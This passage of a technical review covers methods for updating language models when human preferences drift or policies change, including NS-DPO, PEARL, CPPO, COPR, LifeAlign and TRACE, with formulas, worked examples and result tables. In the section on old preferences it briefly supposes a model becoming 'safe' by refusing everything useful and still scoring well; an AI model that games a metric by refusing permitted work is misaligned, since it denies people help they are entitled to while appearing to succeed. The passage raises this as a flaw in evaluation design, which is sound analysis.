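One sudden jump and a hundred small steps in the same direction can use up the same budget, so the result covers both sudden and gradual drift.

The proof splits the model's error into two parts. Learning error comes from having a limited number of noisy comparisons. Tracking error comes from comparisons that reflect preferences people no longer hold. If each step has a similar amount of data and $\gamma$ is not extremely close to 1, the bound has roughly this form, leaving out constants:

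$$\text{regret} \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{d}\left(\underbrace{\sqrt{1-\gamma}}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\frac{B_T}{T(1-\gamma)}}_{\text{tracking}}\right).$$

Lowering $\gamma$ shrinks the tracking error but increases the learning error. Son and colleagues set $\gamma = 1-\sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$, which gives

$$\text{regret} = \tilde{O}\big(d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. Standard methods achieve $n^{-1/2}$ when preferences stand still. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data with a fixed amount of drift, compared with four times as much without any. If preferences keep drifting at a steady pace, $B_T$ grows along with the dataset, and the bound does not shrink at all.

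The formula for $\gamma$ requires knowing $B_T$. In the artificial problem, the ideal weights move a total distance of about 3.1 and $d$ is 8, so the formula gives $\gamma \approx 0.94$, well inside the range that worked. Guessing a quarter of the true drift gives 0.97, which still worked. Guessing a sixteenth gives 0.98, where NS-DPO begins to behave like ordinary DPO. The square root makes the formula fairly insensitive to errors in the guess, but nobody can measure how far the ideal weights move for real human preferences. *ANACONDA* (2022), which studies a related problem where a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees which one wins, calls prior knowledge of the drift a "highly impractical assumption" and looks for methods that adapt without it.

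### Tests on Llama 2

For their language-model experiments, Son and colleagues trained adapters for the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They measured accuracy as Bhandari and colleagues did, so 50% is neutral. They took the test labels only from the newest preferences.

One set of experiments used survey questions on global issues. The training labels followed American opinion for the first 33 steps, shifted gradually, and followed opinion in Germany, Japan or Brazil for the last 33. NS-DPO reached more than 60% accuracy on new questions, compared with about 55% for DPO and the related method IPO, neither of which discounts old data. These scores are low partly because the researchers drew labels at random in proportion to each country's divided opinions, so some labels were unpredictable.

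Writing the time step into each prompt and training with ordinary DPO hardly helped. The model would have had to learn from the examples that a number in the prompt determined which answer was better, and then extrapolate to a final step that was absent from training.

To test sudden changes, the researchers labelled 10,000 pairs with one reward model before the change and another after it. The change came at step 51, 66 or 81, and the two reward models disagreed on 50% to 100% of the pairs. With $\gamma = 0.95$, NS-DPO stayed above 50% accuracy in every case. DPO did about as well when at most 70% of the labels changed, but it did worse than NS-DPO as the disagreement grew. The gap reached 20 points when nearly all the labels changed and the change came late. A late change leaves few new examples, so DPO mostly learns the old preference.

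Another dataset switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety on prompts that often invite harmful answers. NS-DPO again did better, especially after late changes. However, the researchers calculated its discount from the date of the change:

$$\gamma = 1-\frac{\ln 100}{100-t_{\mathrm{cp}}},$$

where $t_{\mathrm{cp}}$ is the step at which the preference switched. For a switch at step 81 this gives about 0.76, a much steeper discount than 0.95. A developer who knew the date could simply have removed the outdated pairs, so this experiment shows what discounting can achieve with good information rather than what it would achieve in ordinary use.

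NS-DPO also beat DPO by more than 10 points when the same switch happened gradually, though the result depended on $\gamma$. The published formula for this drift shifts the mixture in the wrong direction, from safety to helpfulness, which is probably a misprint. If the experiment used the formula as printed, the drift included two sudden jumps.

When the labels did not drift, NS-DPO matched DPO. With $\gamma = 0.95$, its 10,000 pairs averaged out random errors about as well as 3,900 equally weighted ones, so the dataset was presumably large enough that this loss did not hurt performance. A company with only a few hundred comparisons might get worse results from NS-DPO than from DPO if its labels had not drifted.

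### Old preferences that still hold

In the switch from helpfulness to safety, Son and colleagues scored only the new preference, so a model that became safe by refusing everything useful could do well. This is a serious limitation, because these experiments would not have detected the loss of helpfulness that Bhandari and colleagues found after harmlessness training.

NS-DPO discounts every preference at the same rate, even when the underlying rule has not changed. Suppose a developer collected 1,000 refusals of requests for lethal doses, 50 at each of the first 20 steps. By step 101, with $\gamma = 0.95$, these refusals have the same combined weight as 11 new pairs. They still train the model in the right direction, and that may be enough if no newer data contradict them. But a few dozen newer examples of supportive advice about medication could outweigh all 1,000 refusals wherever the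 two interfere. By contrast, methods that protect old preferences, such as replay, keep the old refusals influential.

One remedy would be a separate discount for each kind of preference, with $\gamma = 1$ for the rule on lethal doses and a lower value for tone or formatting. Somebody would then have to sort the comparisons and decide how quickly each kind goes out of date. Son and colleagues did not test this. In their experiments on sudden changes, at least half the labels were reversed. A policy revision that changes a few rules would reverse far fewer, so discounting all the old data at one rate would help less.

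In the anxiety example, the developer knows when the policy changed and which answers it affects, so they don't need to estimate anything from the age of the data. Discounting old data makes more sense for ratings from the public, whose preferences may shift unannounced. Even then, the old pairs stay in the dataset, and a mixture of old and new comparisons can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

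### How real preferences change

Son and colleagues simulated all the preference drift they studied. Evidence from real people suggests that a judgment's age is often a poor guide to whether it still holds.

The largest body of evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one, declare a tie or say both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among individual voters who used the site for at least a month. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast and this share was rising fastest, there was no trend in how often the stronger model won.

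DPO learns from which of two answers won, and that kind of judgment stayed stable. If a company's data drifted in this way, discounting old comparisons would lose useful information for no benefit. However, the result is an average over all subjects, and the voting records contain no text. People could have come to prefer a different tone, or more open answers about mental health, without changing how often the stronger model won.

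Scores for single answers are more vulnerable to rising standards, because "acceptable" can mean something different a year later. Researchers can correct for this without discarding old scores. In the Arena data, estimating each month's severity from votes on other unchanged models reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a method for training agents with live human feedback, compares only scores that a person gave within the same five-second window, when their standard has had little time to change. Old windows remain useful because each comparison stays within one window.

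An annotator may also change their judgment of a comparison by chance. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators who judged 75 comparisons twice favoured the same answer both times in only 68% of them. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. A person whose preference never changes but who picks the answer they don't prefer 20% of the time would also agree with themselves 68% of the time. NS-DPO would give the later of two such judgments more weight, although it is no more reliable than the earlier one.

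In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues looked for both noise and genuine change in people's preferences. They asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and repeated six of the cases. People changed their answers to repeated cases about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. For the participants whose answers and apparent reasoning varied most, models trained on one session usually became less accurate over time. Constant random noise would not cause this decline, so some of the change was probably real, although these participants may instead have become noisier.

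Many of the more consistent participants relied on fewer features of the patients in later sessions. If this was because they had worked out what mattered to them, their latest answers deserve more weight. But they may just as easily have been tired, in which case their earlier answers were more careful and giving old data less weight would favour the worse answers. Keswani and colleagues conclude that reweighting suits genuine changes in preference and noise-resistant training suits random ones, but that it is rarely possible to tell from choices alone which kind has occurred. They recommend asking people for their reasons.

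People can also change a judgment because they have learned something. Participants in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) often revised their ratings after acting on a model's answer, especially their ratings of accuracy and relevance. They may have wanted accurate advice all along and only later found out whether they had received it. The later rating is better evidence here because the person has seen the outcome. A recent comparison by someone who has not yet tried the advice does not have this advantage.

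Repeated opinion surveys provide dated records of real opinion. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compared language models with successive survey waves and found that the models matched the latest wave best. Training on earlier waves and testing on a later one would show whether NS-DPO can follow a real change in opinion. Questions on which opinion stayed the same would show how much discounting old data hurts performance when that data is still valid.

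### Forgetting only what has changed

*Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2022) distinguishes passive methods, which gradually devalue old data, from active ones, which try to detect a change and then discard the data from before it. NS-DPO is passive. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, take a more active approach and try to discard only outdated knowledge. They use a small network to learn each user's tastes, without retraining the language model. The network picks one of several candidate answers, then receives the user's rating of that answer.

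The network describes each combination of user and answer as a list of features, $g$. A matrix $A$ records how much evidence it has collected in each direction of the feature space, and its uncertainty about an answer is $\sqrt{g^\top A^{-1}g}$. Normally this uncertainty only falls as data accumulate, so the system stops trying alternatives. PEARL raises it again when a prediction is worse than usual for that user:

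$$A^{-1} \leftarrow A^{-1} + \eta\,(r-\hat r)^2\,gg^\top,$$

where $r$ is the user's rating, $\hat r$ is the prediction and $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. A cap keeps the uncertainty from exceeding its level before any data arrived. If a user who liked short answers starts to prefer long ones, the errors should raise uncertainty about length and leave what the system knows about formality mostly intact.

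If a change affects $s$ out of $d$ directions, uniform forgetting, which discounts old data in every direction, creates about $d/s$ times as much total uncertainty as discounting it only in the $s$ directions that changed. The network has 128 directions, so if five of them change, the ratio is about 25.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on ratings that 1,500 people gave to answers from 21 language models. They simulated drift by reversing the ratings of some users. The table shows the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they did this for half of the users. Perfect choices would have scored 0.875.

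| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| PEARL without restored uncertainty | 0.616 |
| Always picking the answer with the highest predicted rating | 0.601 |
| Sliding window of 1,000 interactions | 0.560 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |
| Network that stops learning after the change | 0.541 |

Without drift, PEARL scored 0.681 and always picking the highest prediction scored 0.684, so PEARL's caution lowered its score only slightly. Uniform discounting also did worse than PEARL. The comparison with sliding windows is less conclusive, because the largest of the three windows did best and a larger one might have done better.

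The scores also come after ten passes through the same interactions, which real users would not repeat. After one pass with half the users reversed, PEARL had no significant lead over picking the highest prediction. With a quarter of users reversed it was 1.3 points behind, and with three quarters reversed it was 4.7 points ahead.

The simulated change reversed everything an affected user liked, including any preference for factual accuracy. The experiment therefore tests whether PEARL can distinguish users who changed from users who didn't, but not whether it can keep one person's valid preferences while dropping an outdated one, the problem NS-DPO leaves open. PEARL also can only choose among answers that existing models produce, so it cannot help a user with anxiety if every candidate is a refusal.

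*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) avoids retraining in another way, by having a reward model infer the current preference from examples in its prompt. Choices alone do not always identify the underlying reward, so the method also uses how long people took to decide. When preferences change, a developer could replace the examples instead of reweighting years of data, but would still have to know which examples were current.

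## How can a model learn new preferences and keep earlier ones?

NS-DPO gives every old comparison less influence, even when the preference behind it has not changed. But a developer who only wants to add a preference needs the model to learn the new one and keep the others at full strength.

### Retraining on all the data

The most thorough method is to retrain on old and new preferences together. In iterated RLHF, developers add the new comparisons to all the old ones, then retrain both the reward model and the language model. Because the model never trains on one preference alone, learning a new one is less likely to make it forget the others.

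Retraining on all the data at every update takes much more compute. If ten updates bring equal amounts of data, the model has to process 55 datasets instead of 10. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024) add in *CPPO* that privacy concerns can prevent such retraining, and that a team adapting someone else's open model may not have access to the data used to train it.

Retraining also doesn't resolve contradictions in the data, such as old refusals of the anxiety question alongside new supportive answers, so it works well only when all the data is consistent.

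### Replay and penalties on weights

Replay applies the same idea with less training. Developers keep a small sample of old comparisons and mix it into each new dataset. With a 5% sample, the ten updates above would take about 12 datasets' worth of training instead of 55.

*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how much replay helps when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model learns six sets of preferences in sequence. Average backward transfer, the change in performance on earlier sets after training on later ones, was −13.36 points with plain sequential training and −4.46 points with replay.

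Replay does not always prevent forgetting. *Thomson* (2026), which describes how to give a large model new knowledge and then align it, reports that supervised fine-tuning could quickly erode general abilities even when the broad training mix included general replay data. DPO was much more robust. In Shenfeld and colleagues' chemistry experiment, however, SimPO, a relative of DPO, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

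Another approach makes important weights harder to change, as CPO does, instead of keeping old examples. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises the square of each weight's movement, scaled by how sensitive the old behaviour is to that weight. Developers need old data only to estimate these sensitivities, which they can do before they lose access to the data. In Li and colleagues' experiment, EWC had a backward transfer of −8.75, so it helped less than replay.

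### CPPO: weighting each answer

RLHF often uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each training step can change the probability of an answer. Continual PPO (CPPO) adds a term that keeps the new model close to the previous one, and sets how much to learn and how much to preserve separately for each answer.

Leaving out a term that trains PPO's estimate of future reward, CPPO maximises

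$$\mathbb{E}\Big[w_L(x)\,L_{\mathrm{PPO}}(x) \;-\; w_R(x)\big(\log \pi_\theta(x)-\log\pi_{t-1}(x)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $x$ is a prompt with its answer, $\pi_{t-1}$ is the model from the previous stage, $w_L$ is the learning weight and $w_R$ is the retention weight. Both weights normally equal 1. They change when an answer's probability and reward are both unusual, meaning at least $k$ standard deviations from the average.

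| Probability of the answer | Reward | Learning weight | Retention weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Raised | Raised | The model already does well here |
| High | Low | Raised | Lowered | The model has a bad habit to unlearn |
| Low | High | Raised | Lowered | The model should give this good answer more often |
| Low | Low | Lowered | Lowered | The answer is probably noise |

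Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of setting the weights. The simpler one raises or lowers them in proportion to how unusual the answer is, within fixed limits. For rare answers with high rewards, the printed formulas do the reverse of what the table shows, presumably because of a misprint. The other method fits two weights for each answer in a batch, keeping them close to 1 while favouring the pattern in the table, and then discards them.

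CPPO assumes that the old data is unavailable, so it has to preserve behaviour using answers to new prompts. Luo and colleagues identified this reliance on new prompts as a weakness of GRPO's KL penalty. CPPO's derivation also assumes that the old and new reward models give about the same scores on old prompts. This is reasonable when a developer adds a new subject, but false when a policy change reverses an old judgment, because the model would then have to change its answer to an old prompt to score well.

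The experiment used human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. A small GPT-2 model learned first from posts about relationships, then from 28 other categories such as books, travel and cooking. A larger reward model, trained on all the comparisons, scored the summaries. The table gives this score for the final model on all the test posts, and the change in the score on relationship posts during the second stage. ROUGE measures how much wording a summary shares with one written by a person.

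| Method | Final score | Change on relationship posts | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, unprotected reward model | 2.50 | −0.14 | 0.186 |
| PPO, protected reward model | 2.61 | −0.08 | 0.188 |
| Iterated RLHF | 2.67 | −0.06 | 0.200 |
| PPO with EWC | 2.80 | −0.04 | 0.196 |
| CPPO, weights set by formula | 3.10 | +0.16 | 0.179 |
| CPPO, fitted weights | 3.21 | +0.16 | 0.179 |

The first two rows show that a reward model can also forget. After training on the second group of posts, its accuracy on comparisons from the first group fell from 74.4% to 69.7%. With memory aware synapses (MAS), another penalty on changing important weights, it fell only to 72.0%. If a reward model forgets, a language model trained against it learns from outdated or damaged scores, even if the language model retains its own behaviour well.

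CPPO also outperformed iterated RLHF, which had access to all the data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the instability of PPO, whose KL divergence and prediction errors tended to jump suddenly during training. Retraining on all the data is therefore not a true upper limit on performance, because a model can still learn poorly from the right data.

CPPO's lead came mostly from training better on one set of preferences, rather than from retaining earlier ones. After the first stage, before there was anything to forget, it already scored 3.18 against 2.63 for PPO. That gap of 0.55 accounts for nearly all of its final lead of 0.60 over PPO with the protected reward model. However, CPPO did improve on relationship posts during the second stage, while every other method got worse.

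The referee's scores also exaggerate the improvement. CPPO's summaries averaged 3.21, higher than the 2.90 for summaries written by people. When both methods used larger GPT-2 models and people rated summaries of 100 posts, the human summaries scored highest at 4.90, followed by CPPO's at 4.73 and PPO's at 4.37. CPPO's low ROUGE score may be another sign that the model learned to write summaries that the reward model scores highly.

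The weighting seems to matter. With every retention weight fixed at 1, the score after the first stage fell to 2.48, below ordinary PPO, because the model preserved bad answers as strongly as good ones. With every learning weight fixed at 1 instead, the score was 2.84.

### COPR: storing old targets

Continual optimal policy regularisation (*COPR*; Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) keeps a small sample of old examples. Unlike ordinary replay, it stores how likely the model should be to give each answer, then limits how far later training can move the model from those values.

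COPR starts from the closed-form solution for RLHF, with the model from the previous stage, $\pi_{t-1}$, as the reference model. Nobody can calculate the term $Z(x)$ in that solution in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. COPR avoids it by considering only the set $Y$ of answers that people have ranked. If $r_t$ is the reward for the new preference, the target share of each answer is

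$$P_t^*(y|Y)=\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y|x)\,e^{r_t(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'\in Y}\pi_{t-1}(y'|x)\,e^{r_t(x,y')/\beta}},$$

and $Z(x)$ cancels.

The method calculates rewards from the ranking, so it doesn't need a reward model. An earlier version of the paper, *COPR* (2024), gives the $j$-th worst of $J$ answers a reward of $(2j-J-1)/J$. With two answers, the worse one gets −0.5 and the better one gets +0.5. The published version keeps the rewards evenly spaced but draws their range at random for each prompt.

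Suppose the old model divides its probability between two answers 0.6 to 0.4, and people now prefer the second. With $\beta = 1$, the target for the first answer is

$$\frac{0.6\,e^{-0.5}}{0.6\,e^{-0.5}+0.4\,e^{0.5}}\approx 0.36,$$

and the target for the second is 0.64. The new preference changes the order, but the model still gives the first answer a good share.

The size of the change depends on $\beta$ and on where the model starts. With $\beta = 0.1$, the second answer's target would be 0.9999, which is finite but not moderate. If the model refused the anxiety question 95% of the time, the target for the supportive answer in a single update with $\beta = 1$ would be only about 13%, up from 5%.

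Training then minimises the squared difference between the logarithm of the model's share and the logarithm of the target share, averaged over the ranked answers. The earlier version used KL divergence, which gives little weight to answers the model rarely produces, even though one of them may be the answer people now want. COPR also trains the model directly on the best answer. Without this, the ranked answers could have the right shares while their total probability shrank towards zero.

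### The constraints on old preferences

For each stored example, COPR keeps the old target shares, which take up only a few numbers. Let $D_i(\theta)$ be the average squared distance from the stored targets of preference $i$. While learning preference $t$, COPR solves

$$\min_\theta\; J_t(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_i(\theta)\le d_i\;\text{ for every } i<t,$$

where $J_t$ is the loss on the new preference and $d_i$ is the distance when the new stage begins. The model may learn whatever it likes as long as it gets no further from the old targets. But a small loss in one stage can become the accepted level in the next, because each stage sets its own limit.

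COPR enforces these limits with a multiplier $\lambda_i$ for each old preference. It minimises a weighted average of $J_t$ and the excess distances $D_i-d_i$, and adjusts each multiplier after every step:

$$\ln\lambda_i \leftarrow \ln\lambda_i+\alpha\,\lambda_i\,(D_i-d_i).$$

If $\lambda_i = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the multiplier rises to about 1.05 when the distance is 0.5 above its limit and falls to about 0.95 when the distance is 0.5 below it. The multiplier therefore protects an old preference more when the model is losing it and less when the model is retaining it, so developers don't have to choose a fixed balance in advance.

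### Why DPO overfits replayed pairs

DPO has no such stopping point because its loss keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected answers grows. Each time a pair returns in replay, training widens the gap further. The table continues the example of the 0.6 and 0.4 probabilities, with $\beta = 1$ and the old model as the reference.

| Share of the preferred answer | DPO loss | COPR loss |
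|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.693 | 0.25 |
| 0.64 | 0.313 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.071 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 0.007 | 6.47 |

Once the gap exceeds 0.64, COPR trains the model to narrow it, while DPO still trains the model to widen it, though less strongly as the gap grows. But if developers replace the reference model at the start of each stage, as Bhandari and colleagues did in their experiments without replay, the measured gap returns to zero, and DPO updates the model as strongly on a replayed pair as on a new one.

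Zhang and colleagues found that during training with DPO, the difference in probability between the chosen and rejected answers in the replay sample grew markedly as the model learned new tasks. The model's writing also became more repetitive. The proportion of two-word sequences that were distinct was 0.69 in human text, 0.66 with COPR and 0.42 with DPO.

### COPR's results

In the main test, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model learned three tasks in turn: helpful and harmless dialogue, summaries of Reddit posts, and positive endings for film reviews. COPR and DPO both had access to 5% of the old data. A different scoring model rated each task from 0 to 1.

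| Method | Dialogue | Summaries | Film reviews | Average | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated RLHF | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.692 | 0.786 | not reported |
| COPR | 0.866 | 0.789 | 0.680 | 0.778 | −0.019 |
| DPO with replay | 0.828 | 0.775 | 0.672 | 0.758 | −0.024 |
| CPPO | 0.821 | 0.756 | 0.649 | 0.742 | −0.031 |
| Supervised fine-tuning with EWC | 0.792 | 0.771 | 0.645 | 0.736 | −0.013 |

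In one version of the paper, COPR came close to full retraining and forgot slightly less than DPO with replay. In the 2024 version, COPR's average was almost the same, at 0.774, but its backward transfer was −0.029, so it forgot slightly more than DPO. The difference changed sign between versions, so it is too small to support a claim about which method forgets less.

The final average is better evidence, but most of COPR's lead over DPO came from learning rather than retention. With three tasks, the final average equals the average score just after learning each task plus two thirds of backward transfer. By this calculation, COPR averaged 0.791 just after learning and DPO averaged 0.774, a difference of 0.017 out of COPR's final lead of 0.020. EWC forgot the least of the methods in the table but had the lowest final average because the model had learned less to begin with.

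Removing COPR's constraints lowered the average to 0.712 and backward transfer to −0.056. Keeping the constraints but fixing every multiplier at 1 gave an average of 0.759, almost the same as DPO with replay. This suggests that COPR's lead comes from the adjustable multipliers and that a finite target alone would not have been enough, although the target may still explain why COPR's answers were more varied.

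In the 2024 version, a larger replay sample helped modestly. Increasing it from 1% to 10% of the old data raised the average from 0.764 to 0.784 and reduced the loss on old tasks from 0.041 to 0.019. A 2% sample did slightly better than a 5% one, so part of the variation is noise.

The methods ranked differently on another benchmark, for which Zhang and colleagues divided questions from 18 online communities into three groups and trained on each in turn. CPPO averaged 0.890, ahead of iterated RLHF at 0.879, COPR at 0.877 and DPO with replay at 0.858. The groups differed only in subject, not in type of task, which suits CPPO because its reward model has less to forget.

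### LifeAlign: a gated loss

LifeAlign, the method that Li and colleagues propose, combines replay with two other safeguards. The first is a change to the DPO loss. If $m$ is the margin, meaning the expression inside the sigmoid in DPO, the new loss is

$$-\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)^2\log\sigma(m).$$

The squared factor works as a gate that nearly closes when the model already ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, so the pair has almost no influence. Unlike COPR, this loss has no finite target. It limits overfitting to replayed pairs because the strength of its push, meaning the size of the gradient with respect to the margin, shrinks much faster than DPO's as the margin grows. The table shows the gate and the strength of the push.

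| Margin | Gate | Push under DPO | Push under LifeAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 1.08 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.005 |

Li and colleagues describe the gate as close to 1 for new or poorly learned pairs, which would make the loss nearly identical to DPO. But before the model has moved from its reference, every pair has a margin of zero and a gate of only 0.25. The gradient with respect to the margin is then 60% as large as DPO's, because the gate also changes with the margin. LifeAlign therefore starts with weaker updates on new preferences than its description implies, and its gradient is larger than DPO's only on pairs that the model gets clearly wrong.

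After each stage, LifeAlign stores a fifth of the new preference pairs in a fixed-size replay memory, deleting the oldest pairs when the memory is full. Over a long series of updates, it would stop replaying the earliest preferences even if they still applied.

### Cleaning and combining updates

The other safeguard applies after training on each preference, when LifeAlign first removes what it treats as noise from the change to the adapter. It uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix of weight changes into separate patterns and gives each a strength, called a singular value. LifeAlign keeps the fewest patterns that together account for at least 90% of the sum of the squared strengths. If the strengths are 10, 4, 2 and 1, the squares add up to 121. The strongest pattern accounts for 83% of this and the first two for 96%, so LifeAlign keeps two.

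It then splits the cleaned update into a part that lies along the directions of updates from earlier stages and a part at right angles to them. It halves the first part and keeps the second whole. If an earlier update pointed along $(1,0)$ and the new one is $(-0.6,\,0.8)$, the model receives $(-0.3,\,0.8)$.

This step treats any overlap between updates as conflict. An update of $(0.6,\,0.8)$ would reinforce the earlier one, but LifeAlign would halve its first component too. If a new policy completely reversed the old rule, with an update of $(-1,0)$, LifeAlign would make only half of the change.

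The overlap may also be small. When Bhandari and colleagues trained on two preferences in sequence, the second stage moved the adapter by 5% to 16% of its length, almost exactly at right angles to the first stage's update, so halving the overlap would have changed almost nothing. Li and colleagues got better results by halving the overlap than by leaving it unchanged, so the updates may have overlapped more in their experiment, which had more stages and different data.

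### LifeAlign's results

The six datasets cover general instructions, everyday questions, harmlessness, helpfulness, safety and truthfulness. Each score in the table is the average of three measures. BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L measure overlap in wording with a reference answer, and the third is a rating by another language model.

| Method | Average backward transfer | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | −13.36 | 22.34 |
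| EWC | −8.75 | 26.09 |
| CPPO | −8.40 | 25.89 |
| Replay | −4.46 | 32.22 |
| L2P, separate learned prompts | +1.85 | 18.81 |
| LifeAlign | +0.91 | 37.67 |
| A separate model for each dataset | – | 36.94 |
| Joint training on all six | – | 38.00 |

LifeAlign almost matched joint training, and its performance on earlier datasets rose slightly. Backward transfer alone is not enough to judge a method. L2P had the best backward transfer but the worst final score because the model learned so little that it had little to forget.

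The wording measures are poor evidence about preferences, since a good answer can be worded completely differently from the reference. On the language model's ratings alone, LifeAlign scored 57.4, replay 49.1 and joint training 57.0. Adding only the gated loss to replay raised the rating to 51.8, while adding only the cleaning and projection raised it to 55.6. Most of the gain over replay therefore came from the cleaning and projection, which LifeAlign applies to the weights after training.

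LifeAlign's advantage over replay depended on the model. With Llama 3.1, LifeAlign's rating was 60.8 and replay's was 57.3. With Mistral, the ratings were 60.1 and 59.4, a small gain for a more complicated method. Mistral's performance on earlier tasks also fell slightly under LifeAlign, with a backward transfer of −1.7 on this measure.

CPPO's poor result may reflect how Li and colleagues adapted the method more than the method itself. They wrote their own version and describe giving every baseline a round of supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, whereas the original CPPO relies on PPO and a reward model.

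### What the benchmarks measure

*CPPO* opens with the example of public attitudes changing during the COVID-19 pandemic, from the first outbreak to herd immunity. Its experiment instead changes the topic of the posts the model summarises, from relationships to cooking and travel, while preferences about what makes a good summary stay the same.

Li and colleagues criticise this benchmark for dividing a single dataset in two, and COPR's for having only three tasks. Their own benchmark is longer and adds truthfulness, but its successive tasks still cover different subjects or qualities. The prompt usually shows the model which task it faces. For example, a Reddit post needs a summary, while an unfinished film review needs a cheerful ending. The model can learn both behaviours because the same prompt rarely calls for both. Joint training is therefore a sensible standard of comparison here, but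 it would not be if the datasets gave opposite answers to the same questions.

These benchmarks therefore measure retention across subjects, which developers need when they extend a model to new uses. They don't measure whether a model can replace its answer to one question while keeping its other answers, so a method could score very well on all of them by making old answers almost impossible to change.

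The experiments by Bhandari and colleagues come closer to testing a change in preferences, because they vary how the two preferences relate. They also show that results depend heavily on the measure. In one run, later safety training reduced accuracy on helpfulness from 67% to 57%, while the average margin in favour of the helpful answers doubled. The average rose because large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on many others. But the experiments only add a second preference and never withdraw the first.

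Rankings from one benchmark may not hold on another. CPPO ranked first on its own test and on the questions from online communities, but it ranked behind DPO with replay on COPR's three tasks. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, none of seven continual fine-tuning methods was best on both average performance and forgetting. Task order also affected results, with simple sequential training averaging 34 in one order and 56 in another. In the 2024 version of COPR, the average was steadier, between 0.762 and 0.784 over four orders, but the average loss on old tasks ranged from 0.006 to 0.049.

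Chen and colleagues call for tests that follow a model over a long series of updates. They warn that test data from earlier stages may be missing or may no longer reflect how people use the model. A series with real policy changes would also need new labels at each stage, so that the model gets credit for dropping an answer that is no longer right.

A policy change would also require changes to the methods. If the developer in the anxiety example used COPR, the stored refusals would hold the model to the old policy until someone removed them. With LifeAlign, the replay memory would contain the same refusals, and the projection would weaken the update meant to reverse them. Deleting the outdated examples would stop them from preserving the old preference, but the model would still need training to reverse it.

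## How can a model be retrained when a new rule contradicts an old one?

Sen Sharma and colleagues propose reusing old human comparisons instead of paying for new ones each time the policy changes. Their method, TRACE (Triage and Re-align by Alignment Conflict Evaluation), has another language model judge the old answers again under the new policy, since the prompts and answers are still useful and only the judgments are out of date. They released the paper in November 2025 and presented a revised version at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

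### Unlearning as a way to change policy

Machine unlearning trains a model to stop producing certain material, such as private data. Developers can also use it on answers that a new policy forbids. One method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), uses the DPO loss without a preferred answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right).$$

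The loss falls as the unwanted answer $y$ becomes less likely than it was under the reference model, but the formula doesn't specify what should replace it. If training cuts the probability of a refusal from 95% to 10%, the lost probability could go to supportive advice, a reworded refusal or nonsense, and the loss would be the same. Sen Sharma and colleagues warn that suppressing answers that are merely out of date can damage general abilities.

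Unlearning to Align (U2A), the baseline in their experiments, gives more weight to the examples whose removal should most improve the model's overall alignment. But it requires a list of answers to remove, and a new policy does not include one.

### The false dichotomy

When a new policy rules out the preferred answer in an old pair, the obvious fix of swapping the labels can fail, because the rejected answer may break the new rules too. Sen Sharma and colleagues call the assumption behind swapping a false dichotomy. Suppose annotators compared two replies to the anxiety question, a flat refusal and a suggestion to have a few drinks before work, and sensibly chose the refusal. If the new policy requires constructive help, the refusal is now wrong, but swapping the labels would train the model to recommend alcohol.

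TRACE therefore has the judge check each answer separately, which gives four possible results.

| Old preferred answer | Old rejected answer | Set | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the new policy | Complies | Invert | The model learns to prefer the old rejected answer |
| Breaks the new policy | Breaks it too | Punish | Both answers become less likely |
| Complies | Breaks the new policy | Retain | The model stays close to its old behaviour |
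| Complies | Complies | Retain | The model stays close to its old behaviour |

The last row matters when a policy permits something without requiring it. If the new policy only allows supportive advice, the judge could pass both the advice and the old refusal. TRACE would then put the pair in the retain set and keep the model refusing. In the experiment behind the anxiety example, the new policy also required constructive alternatives on sensitive topics where possible, so the judge could fail a bare refusal.

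### One pair in each set

As before, $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. The reference model is the model from before the update, and

$$\rho(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

measures how much more likely an answer has become since then. The examples below use $\beta = 0.3$, the setting that Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2026) give in *TRACE*, the code repository for the revised paper.

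An invert pair might contain a refusal to discuss anxiety, which annotators chose, and a suggestion to try breathing exercises, which they rejected. Its loss is the DPO loss with the answers reversed:

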